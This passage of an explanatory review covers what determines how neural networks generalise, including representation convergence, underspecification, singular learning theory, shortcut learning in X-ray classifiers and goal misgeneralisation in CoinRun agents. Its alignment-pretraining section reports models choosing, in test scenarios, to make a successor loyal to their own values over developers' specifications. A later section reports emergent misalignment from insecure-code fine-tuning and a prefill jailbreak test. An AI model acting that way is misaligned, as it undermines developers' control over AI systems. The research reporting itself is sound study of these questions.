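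Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, found that this agreement weakens as noise decreases. They gave two models, trained on separate datasets, real photos with a little noise added. At the lowest noise level, the cosine similarity between the models' changes to the image was 0.55, where 1 would mean the same direction. The models had learned the same broad layout of a face but not the same fine detail.

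Zhang and colleagues also found no such agreement in two older kinds of image generator, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders. This is weaker evidence against Betker than it looks, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, rotating the noise in these generators does not change the range of images they produce. Two of them could therefore learn the same range of faces and still turn the same noise into different faces.

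A more serious problem is that the diffusion models agree only because they do not fully minimise their training loss. Zhang and colleagues derived the exact minimum for a finite set of photos, and a model that reached it could only reproduce those photos. The two networks trained on separate sets of faces would then have produced no images in common. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the agreement to the networks' inductive bias, which steers them towards similar ways of filling in what the photos do not determine. If so, architecture contributes more than efficiency, and different architectures agree partly because their biases are alike.

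### Whether the insides converge too

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks also come to represent things internally in the same way, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. They argue that all such data come from one world, which a network has to model to do many tasks well. Fewer representations work as the number of tasks grows. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

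Huh and colleagues derived the shared representation that some networks would reach by learning which things occur together. The similarity of two items would be, up to a constant, the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than chance predicts. If beaches and the sea each appeared in 1% of scenes and together in 0.5%, they would co-occur 50 times as often as chance predicts, and their similarity would be ln 50, or about 3.9, up to that constant. Pictures and sentences would give the same similarity if every event produced exactly one picture and one sentence. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so the derivation holds only approximately at best.

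To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues found the $k$ items closest to each item $i$ in each network's activations, and calculated the average overlap:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that predicted text better also placed Wikipedia captions near each other in ways that more closely matched how vision models placed the corresponding images. But the average share of ten nearest neighbours in common reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours per item. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment.

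Later studies disagree about the evidence for convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls it "already overwhelming", but notes that there is no consensus on what the models converge to. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the score depends heavily on the size of the collection, falling from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, a vision model can pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make. Agreement between two image models, or between two text models, held as the collection grew. The paper concludes that image and text models share broad categories but not the finer structure within them.

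Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, measured how much similarity arises by chance by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. Wider and deeper models got higher scores even on shuffled data, partly because the usual method reports the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. After they corrected for chance similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between ability and similarity measured by shared neighbours stayed near 0.85.

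Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies conflict because they test for different degrees of agreement. Ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer test than ten out of 1,024, which accounts for at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues saw. Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for picking the best pair of layers can remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers, overall similarity still rose with the size of the language model. They consider it an open question whether the whole representation converges.

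Betker's claim is about what models produce, so it could be true even if their representations differed. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a broad class of models that includes language models and image classifiers, two models with identical predictions on every input have the same representation up to a linear transformation, provided that the representations use all their dimensions. It also proves that nearly identical predictions do not guarantee similar representations. For example, two classifiers could both be almost certain that a clear photo of a cat shows a cat, even if one places cats next to dogs and the other places them next to trucks. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar mismatch in real image classifiers that performed about equally well. Two such classifiers could make quite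 different mistakes on a blurred photo unlike the training data.

### Errors, copies and gaps

A model that matches its data also matches the faults in the data. In the example of Australia's capital, the model with the lowest possible loss gives "Sydney" a probability of 30%. A larger model or longer training would not correct this, because a model that gave "Canberra" 90% would have a higher loss. Under their hypothesis, Huh and colleagues similarly expect larger models to exaggerate the social biases in their data less but reproduce them more accurately.

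Duplicate pages change the proportions of answers in the training data. If the 70% and 30% came from 100 web pages, and a crawler collected one of the 30 "Sydney" pages another 50 times, "Sydney" would have 80 pages out of 150 and become the more likely answer. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the Pile, a large text collection, fell on a slightly different curve from models trained on a version without duplicates.

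Learning accidental correlations, such as the one between fish and fingers, lowers the loss as much as learning meaningful ones. Cases missing from the training data, such as the negative numbers in the two-neuron example, don't affect the loss.

The 70% is an average over all kinds of text, but a model can learn which kinds are reliable. Suppose half of the pages were encyclopaedia articles, 95% of them right, and half were forum posts, 45% of them right. The average would still be 70%, but a model that recognised an encyclopaedia article would give "Canberra" a probability of 95%. The data therefore determine a different prediction for each kind of context. For a chatbot, an important context is text in which an AI system is speaking.

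### Changing what a model reads about AI

Much of the web's text about AI describes systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes a model behave that way. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models on about 550 billion tokens each, and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary data, and another on data filtered to remove most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

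They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, it is designing its successor and can make the new system loyal either to the developers' specification or to its own values. The researchers had written synthetic documents for about two thirds of the scenarios and held back the rest to see whether any effect would carry over. The table gives the share of bad choices before any fine-tuning:

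| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The models share an architecture and a training method, so comparing them gives much better evidence about the effect of data than comparing commercial chatbots would. The good examples have a large effect that carries over to scenarios the documents did not cover, while the bad examples have a small effect that does not carry over. Guessing would give 50%, so the 45% from the model with ordinary data is close to chance and does not show a strong tendency to behave badly.

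The difference remained after all four models went through the same fine-tuning, which included many safety examples. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary data chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. Adding the good examples lowered the average score across seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

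Some results fit the simple view less well. After fine-tuning, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary data. Someone who knew only the data would probably have predicted the opposite. Timing also mattered. Models given the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining made bad choices 15.2% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 13.2% for models given them throughout, although the first group received only about a tenth as many. If training always ended at the minimum of the loss, the order of the data would make no difference.

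Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per dataset, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. Picking one of two written options is also far simpler than acting over many steps, which models of this size cannot do well.

Other groups are extending this approach. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) puts demonstrations of the desired assistant into pretraining, on the grounds that pretraining covers a far broader range of contexts than fine-tuning. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) tests a single value, compassion for animals, and illustrates how the objective changes which tokens a model learns from. A model trained on whole documents learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens, while one trained only on the assistant's answers in conversations learned from about 0.19 million.

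### Where the argument stops

The cross-entropy argument applies to one context at a time. The loss over the whole training distribution weights each context by its frequency $p(x)$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_x p(x)\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

If a context accounts for only one in every billion contexts in the data, an error of 5 nats there adds only 0.000000005 nats to the model's average loss. Training therefore puts very little pressure on the model to correct the error, which is consistent with the disagreement over rare tokens that Fehlauer and colleagues found.

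The argument also assumes that the network has enough capacity to match the data and that training reaches the minimum. A network that is too small must make errors, and its architecture affects where. Even a large network may learn a less accurate solution because that solution is simpler. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a result from Bayesian statistics in which the preferred solution has the lowest value of roughly $n\ell + \lambda \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $\ell$ is the loss and $\lambda$ measures complexity. Suppose an accurate solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a simpler one and a complexity 10 higher. With 10,000 examples, its lower loss reduces the total by 10 but its complexity adds 92, so the simpler solution is preferred. With a million examples, the reduction is 1,000 and the addition is 138, so the accurate solution is preferred. Gradient descent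 need not follow this rule, but if it does, a model can learn the wrong solution from error-free data.

More capacity and training are not enough to make the argument hold. Most long passages occur only once in any collection of text. A language model that fully minimised its loss on that collection would therefore predict the rest of each such passage with certainty, just as the diffusion model reproduces its training photos at its exact minimum. Useful models do not reach that minimum, and the loss alone does not determine how they generalise.

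For a context $x$ that never occurs in the data, $p(x)$ is zero, so its term drops out of the loss. If the question "What is the capital of Australia?" never appears in Finnish in the training data, the loss is the same whether the model answers the Finnish question with Canberra, Sydney or Helsinki.

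## The case that training leaves behaviour on new inputs open

Something other than the loss must determine what a model does in contexts missing from its training data, because many different solutions fit that data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. This problem is called underspecification. If it is common, knowing the data and the objective is not enough to predict what a model will do on new inputs.

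### Four rules that fit two kinds of object

Suppose a network sorts objects into classes A and B. Each object is a circle or a square and is red or blue, but the training data contain only red circles, labelled A, and blue squares, labelled B. A rule assigns one of two labels to each of four kinds of object, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Four of them fit the training data perfectly:

| Rule | Red circle | Blue square | Red square | Blue circle |
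|---|---|---|---|---|
| A if red | A | B | A | B |
| A if a circle | A | B | B | A |
| A only if red and a circle | A | B | B | B |
| A if red or a circle | A | B | A | A |

A million more red circles and blue squares would not eliminate any of these rules. Counting the rules doesn't settle how to label a red square either, because two of the four label it A and two label it B. The problem grows quickly with the number of properties. Ten yes-or-no properties give 1,024 kinds of object, and if the training data covered 1,000 of them, about 17 million rules would still fit.

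A trained network will still label a red square, and the label depends on the network's inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions rather than others. A network with two weights can show this. Its colour input is 3 for red and −3 for blue, and its shape input is 1 for a circle and −1 for a square. The network multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and answers A if the total is positive. Because the colour input is three times as large, each step of gradient descent changes the colour weight three times as much as the shape weight.

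Suppose both weights start at zero and training stops when a red circle scores 5. The colour weight is then 1.5 and the shape weight 0.5, so a red square scores 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 and the network labels it by colour. If the shape weight starts at 4 instead, training stops with weights of 0.3 and 4.1. A red square then scores 0.9 − 4.1 = −3.2, and the network labels it by shape. The two networks have identical outputs on every training example and label the red square differently only because they started from different weights.

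*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment on real networks. The researchers trained three very different architectures on simple drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on drawings in which these cues conflicted. All three architectures labelled the drawings almost entirely by colour, and the result varied little over ten random starts. Without colour as a cue, the networks relied on size instead. The researchers found that solutions based on the preferred cues fill far more of the space of possible weights, which they attribute to the cues' simplicity.

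The agreement between the three architectures gives some support to Betker's claim that architecture hardly matters. But every cue in the data predicted the label equally well, so the preference for colour came from a bias that the networks share. Shared biases can also be undesirable. On a set of face photos arranged so that ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well, the same architectures relied most on ethnicity.

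### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In 2020, researchers at Google tested whether underspecification affects practical systems. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The copies were nearly equal on ordinary held-out photos but not on damaged versions of them:

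| Photos | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across copies (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

A copy's score on ordinary photos was a poor predictor of its score on damaged ones. Pairs of copies disagreed on 51% of photos of familiar objects in unusual settings, compared with 24.5% of ordinary photos of the same kinds of object. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

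The seed explains only a small part of the failure on pixelated photos, because all 50 copies lost roughly 56 percentage points and the differences between them were much smaller. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data conflict with the purpose of the model. For example, one classifier for skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Those marks predicted the diagnosis in its data, so any model that fitted the data as well as possible would have used them. Retraining with new seeds can't expose every case of underspecification, because networks with a strong shared bias, such as the one towards colour, all learn the same rule even when the data allow several.

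The random seed can determine whether a small language model succeeds completely or fails completely. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained models to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model should write "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, and both rules give the same result for every question in the training data. The results differ for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

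Qin and colleagues trained models from 50 random seeds on each of several datasets. All the models scored 100% on held-out sentences like those in training. On sentences where the rules disagree, some models' accuracy kept fluctuating during training, and the rest settled at either 100% or 0%. When the training data included sentences favouring each rule, the seed could determine which rule a model learned.

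In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in a model built for real use. They replaced the final attention layer and output weights of a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with random numbers, then trained 80 copies on news articles mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored close to zero on such questions because they didn't answer in the right format. Nearly all the others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. With a model three times as large, or with more than 20% multiple-choice questions, all 80 copies reached about the level of guessing or better.

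This experiment is weaker evidence about new inputs than the grammar task, because multiple-choice questions were part of the training data. It also randomised only the end of the network. Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would be too expensive, so nobody knows how much the largest models would vary between runs.

### From data to structure to behaviour

Such differences fit the view of Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues that data shape a network's internal structure, and that this structure determines how the network generalises. They add that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback also work by changing the data a model effectively learns from. Developers who use these methods therefore program behaviour indirectly, without knowing which structures they are creating.

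In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested the second step of this argument by training 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. One possible rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A stricter rule also requires proper nesting, so it rejects ")(". Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and the models learned to classify such strings almost perfectly.

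On strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, some models followed the counting rule and others followed the nesting rule. A few one-layer models based their answers only on the first bracket. They could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, where it gives too many wrong answers. Li and colleagues suspect that these models learned the first-bracket rule early in training and later suppressed it, but only on familiar strings.

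The number of layers, the random seed and weight decay all influenced which rule a model followed. Weight decay made two-layer models more likely to learn nesting, but one- and three-layer models more likely to learn counting. So even if training tends towards simple rules, the simplest rule depends on the network.

Li and colleagues then examined the models' attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each move information between tokens in their own way. In some models, a head's attention on familiar strings distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. These models usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. The researchers could therefore use activations on familiar inputs to predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones well, which they could not have done from the models' test scores.

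However, the heads did not always implement the rule they predicted. When the researchers forced all attention to be uniform, models with one type of head became worse at applying the nesting rule, but models with the other type became better. Li and colleagues could establish that the heads were a useful sign because they had a collection of hundreds of models to test on new strings, and developers of large language models have no such collection.

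### Why a simpler, less accurate solution can win

The four colour and shape rules all have the same training loss. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a Bayesian result that weighs loss against complexity, so a simple solution can also be more probable than one with a lower loss. The result comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same outputs. The theory mostly concerns Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. A group of similar settings can become probable because they fit the data well or because there are very many of them.

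The complexity λ measures how precisely training has to set the weights. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) explains it using the volume of weight settings that are near a solution and have a loss within some small tolerance of the best. If halving the tolerance divides this volume by $2^\lambda$, the solution has complexity λ. A weight whose loss curve is a U-shaped parabola adds ½ to λ, and a weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing. A complexity difference of 10 is therefore like having 20 more weights that must be set precisely.

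Suppose an accurate solution has a loss lower by $\Delta\ell$ than a simple one, but a complexity higher by $\Delta\lambda$. After $n$ examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is approximately

$$\Delta\lambda \ln n - n\,\Delta\ell$$

This is positive, so the simple solution is more probable, as long as

$$\frac{n}{\ln n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}$$

With a complexity difference of 10 and a loss difference of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1,000, and the preference switches at about 9,100 examples:

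| Examples | Advantage of the simple solution (10 ln *n*) | Advantage of the accurate solution (0.01*n*) | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 85.2 | 50 | 2 million billion to 1 for the simple one |
| 8,000 | 89.9 | 80 | 19,000 to 1 for the simple one |
| 9,000 | 91.0 | 90 | 3 to 1 for the simple one |
| 10,000 | 92.1 | 100 | 2,700 to 1 for the accurate one |

The formula leaves out smaller terms that matter near the switch, but the change is still abrupt. A loss difference of 0.01 could come from a rare exception that the simple solution gets wrong, such as one that occurs in one example in 500 and adds 5 nats to the loss each time. About 18 such cases would have appeared before the switch. If the exception occurred in only one example in 500,000, the switch would come at about 17 million examples.

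Human values include many exceptions and edge cases, so a rule of thumb that complies with a developer's specification on most training inputs may be much simpler than the full specification. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that a model could then learn the rule of thumb, even if the intended behaviour had the lowest possible loss.

When two solutions have the same loss, the second term of the formula is zero, so the odds in favour of the simpler solution keep growing with $n$ as long as the new data is of the same kind. In the example of colour and shape, adding more red circles and blue squares would strengthen the preference for whichever rule is simpler.

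### The gap between Bayesian inference and gradient descent

These results don't apply directly to real training, so the figure of 9,100 examples is not a prediction about any actual network. Bayesian inference compares all settings of the weights at once, while gradient descent follows one path from one starting point and may never come near the most probable solution. Wang and Murfet call the idea that both methods favour the same solutions "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

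Some evidence suggests that the two are related. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment on small transformers in which training first approached a simple solution that worked on new problems, then moved to a more complex one that memorised the training problems. The theory predicts this order if the number of training steps plays the role of $n$. The experiment also shows that a preference for simple solutions can help a network generalise.

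*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies gradient descent with random noise added to each step. Among solutions with equally low loss, the noise pulls the weights towards those with more freedom to vary, which are simpler by the theory's definition. The analysis assumes small steps and very smooth functions, so networks with ReLU neurons would need a separate theory.

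Wang and Murfet tested the connection by using the theory to choose training data. In the bracket task, they estimated how each training example affected the complexity of the counting and nesting solutions, then changed how much each example counted in training and retrained the models with ordinary gradient descent. The share of models that learned each rule shifted as predicted. A successful prediction is better evidence than an explanation after the fact, but this one comes from very small models and a task with two known solutions.

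### The same fine-tuning at different checkpoints

When pretraining stops can matter as much as the seed. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 models throughout pretraining on questions where following a superficial pattern gives the wrong answer. In one test, the prompt lists solved sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4, and one that does the subtraction answers 8. The 32-billion-parameter model was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

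The effect of fine-tuning also depends on which pretraining checkpoint it starts from. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a series of checkpoints on the same examples of insecure code. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples behaves badly more broadly. They measured how much probability each model gave to bad answers to unrelated questions. Fine-tuning made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect reversed repeatedly during pretraining. They conjecture that the internal representations linking insecure code to other bad behaviour break down and recover.

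The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations for the swings. Scores on ten standard datasets were stable across the same checkpoints, so the models were not getting better and worse overall. The swings also appeared when they measured probabilities instead of counting right answers. One more training step barely changed a model's answers, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without eliminating them.

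Wen and colleagues think that general and superficial circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of pretraining may determine which prevail. In a sense this supports those who stress data, because training has only one possible result once the starting weights, the order of the data and every other setting are fixed. But each stretch was a random sample from the same shuffled collection, so a description of the collection would not have revealed which checkpoints would become safer after training on the insecure code.

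The differences can persist after later training. Wen and colleagues picked one checkpoint that had done well on their tests and one that had done badly, and gave both the same general fine-tuning. They then tested both with an attack that writes the first words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The first checkpoint scored 53% for robustness and the second 21%. Because they chose these two for their contrast, the gap doesn't show how much typical checkpoints differ. Larger models relied on superficial patterns less often but showed the same swings on harder questions.

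### When broader data removes the ambiguity

Those who stress data can reply that all these examples involve gaps in the data, which developers can fill. In the colour and shape example, adding one red square labelled B eliminates two of the four rules, and adding one blue circle labelled A then leaves only the shape rule.

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes networks trained to recognise shapes from pictures in which texture strongly predicted the shape. After ordinary training, a small convolutional network got 89% of pictures right when texture and shape matched, but only 5.6% when they conflicted. When training began with random textures, the figures were 88% and 81%. Degrading the pictures while leaving texture predictive helped less, so the improvement came mainly from breaking the correlation early.

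The extra examples can come from a different task. Qin and colleagues trained some models both to form questions and to copy statements word for word. When every copied statement had a clause in the middle, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", most models learned the grammatical rule for questions. None of the 50 seeds produced a model that learned it when no copied statement had such a clause. The training questions were equally ambiguous in both cases.

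The mix of sentences determined which rule the models settled on, and variety in sentence structure made different runs settle on the same one. With fewer than five sentence structures among the copied statements, the models memorised the structures they saw. With between five and 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, it reliably settled on the grammatical rule. But when 99% of the statements were of the simpler kind, more variety in the remaining 1% made the models settle on the wrong rule.

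Zhao and colleagues found that some seeds led to the wrong rule even when every copied statement favoured the right one. They suggest their data may not have been varied enough. Wen and colleagues had more success with a single target. They continued pretraining Olmo 3 on text that had encouraged real subtraction in the original run, and the model's fluctuating answers on that test settled towards the right one. They have not shown that this works for many behaviours at once.

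Broader data can remove an ambiguity when developers know which rules compete and can produce correctly labelled examples on which those rules disagree, but often they don't know which rules compete. In the experiment with faces, the networks labelled the training combinations perfectly, but ethnicity, gender and age together didn't fully explain how. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks were also using a cue that nobody had labelled, and researchers can't deliberately break a correlation with a cue they haven't identified.

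An ordinary held-out test may not reveal how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a tool for proving inequalities that passes its test because the test problems reuse standard forms from the training problems. It then fails on cases such as zero denominators, which were rare in training. The developers can add such cases after a mathematician runs into the failure, but by then the tool is already in use.

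Even when developers know all the relevant properties, the training data covers only some combinations of them, because thirty yes-or-no properties give more than a billion. How the network extends what it learned to the other combinations depends on its inductive bias. Developers also can't collect examples of situations that don't exist yet, such as those that advanced AI systems may bring about.

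## Failures on new inputs that come from the training data

A network's inductive bias determines its behaviour where the training data don't. The data can also lead to the wrong behaviour. An accidental correlation can make a wrong rule more accurate on the training data than the right one, and too little variety can make the two equally accurate. Training on wrong labels rewards memorising irrelevant details. Some examples also imply things about whoever wrote them.

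Most large datasets have many flaws, so finding one after a failure doesn't prove it was the cause. The best evidence comes from retraining the network with only that flaw changed.

### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested the networks on new X-rays from both systems and from a third, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

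A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on their combined test set but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It also scored lower on each training hospital alone, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. A rule that used only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one, scored 0.861 on the combined set.

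A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was right on more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two hospitals. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Covering the token would have done little to prevent this, because nearly three quarters of the regions in a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital.

Like the ink marks in the skin-cancer data, the hospital really helps predict the diagnosis, so more X-rays from the same two hospitals would not remove the shortcut.

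To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate was always 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai, NIH | AUC at the familiar hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9%, 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9%, 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
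| 5%, 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1%, 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1%, 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on familiar data. Unequal rates raised its score on familiar data, which is strong evidence that the network was exploiting the difference. It is less certain that unequal rates lowered its score in Indiana, because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error for the highest and lowest scores overlap.

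Training on data from a single source doesn't reliably prevent the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish emergency-department X-rays from inpatient ones every time, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that networks for detecting COVID-19 lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals, and that training on X-rays from a single region did not solve the problem.

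Testing at another hospital can also fail to reveal a shortcut that works at every hospital. As Zech and colleagues point out, X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube used to treat it. A network that detects the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### A coin that never moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent (a network that chooses actions) to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Nothing else earns points, so the reward matched what the designers wanted. But in every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end. The wrong rule, going to the right-hand end, therefore earned exactly the same reward in training as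 the right one, going to the coin, whereas the shortcut in the X-ray data had improved the network's score.

When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from failures in which an agent can no longer act sensibly.

An agent can hit a coin by accident, so its success rate can make this failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

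This behaviour could have come from a goal of running to the right or a goal of reaching the wall at the end. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued to the right. Their training method also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The same training run had therefore produced two different wrong goals, running to the right in the agent's behaviour and reaching the wall in the critic's estimates.

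Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. The game, the reward and the training method stayed the same, so the coin's fixed position was a cause of the failure.

A rough calculation shows how so few levels can matter. If the coin is always at the end, an agent that ignores it loses nothing. If the agent hits about 55% of moved coins by accident, it loses 10 points in the other 45% of randomised levels. With 2% of levels randomised, it loses an average of 0.09 points per level. This is less than 1% of the maximum score, but it means that agents that go for the coin earn more reward in training.

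The amount of variety needed depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the cheese had always been in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread it over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on its location.

An agent can also learn a wrong goal when that goal only roughly matches the right one in the training data. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

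Because the coin's position was fixed, several goals were consistent with the training data. Langosco and colleagues think inductive bias determined which one the agent learned. They expect agents to favour goals that depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. In a second maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of the cases they counted, which is consistent with the preference for colour that Scimeca and colleagues found in image classifiers.

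### Labels that reward memorising

Models that are more accurate on familiar inputs also tend to be more accurate on new ones. Developers rely on this when they choose the model with the best ordinary test score. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that wrong labels can reverse this relationship.

They fine-tuned more than 400 image classifiers to recognise 30 kinds of object in satellite photos. They arranged the training photos so that the region of the world partly predicted the label, and in one version they also corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. They then compared each model's accuracy on familiar photos with its accuracy on a test set without the added correlation:

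| Training labels | Fit to the training labels | Relationship between familiar and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Complete | Positive |
| Noisy | Complete | Negative |
| Noisy | Incomplete | Positive, but weaker |

The clean-label models show that the regional correlation alone did not cause the reversal. The last row shows that noisy labels did not cause it unless the models memorised them, which early stopping, for example, could prevent. Other experiments suggested that the misleading correlation was also necessary.

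A small example shows how memorising a wrong label can cause errors on new inputs. Suppose a classifier adds two weighted inputs and chooses the first class if the total is positive. The useful input is 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, and has a weight of 1. The irrelevant input is 1 if the photo shows snow and 0 otherwise. Only one training photo in 1,000 shows snow, and it belongs to the first class but is labelled as the second. A weight of −2 on snow fits that label, because 1 − 2 = −1. On photos like the training ones, this weight causes about one error in 1,000. If half of the new photos show snow and half of those belong to the first class, the classifier gets a quarter of the new photos wrong.

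Real images have many irrelevant features, and a network may use a large number of them to memorise wrong labels. For a linear classifier that uses $k$ irrelevant features, Sanyal and colleagues proved that a shift in those features can make it misclassify an input it had classified correctly with a probability of at least

$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}$$

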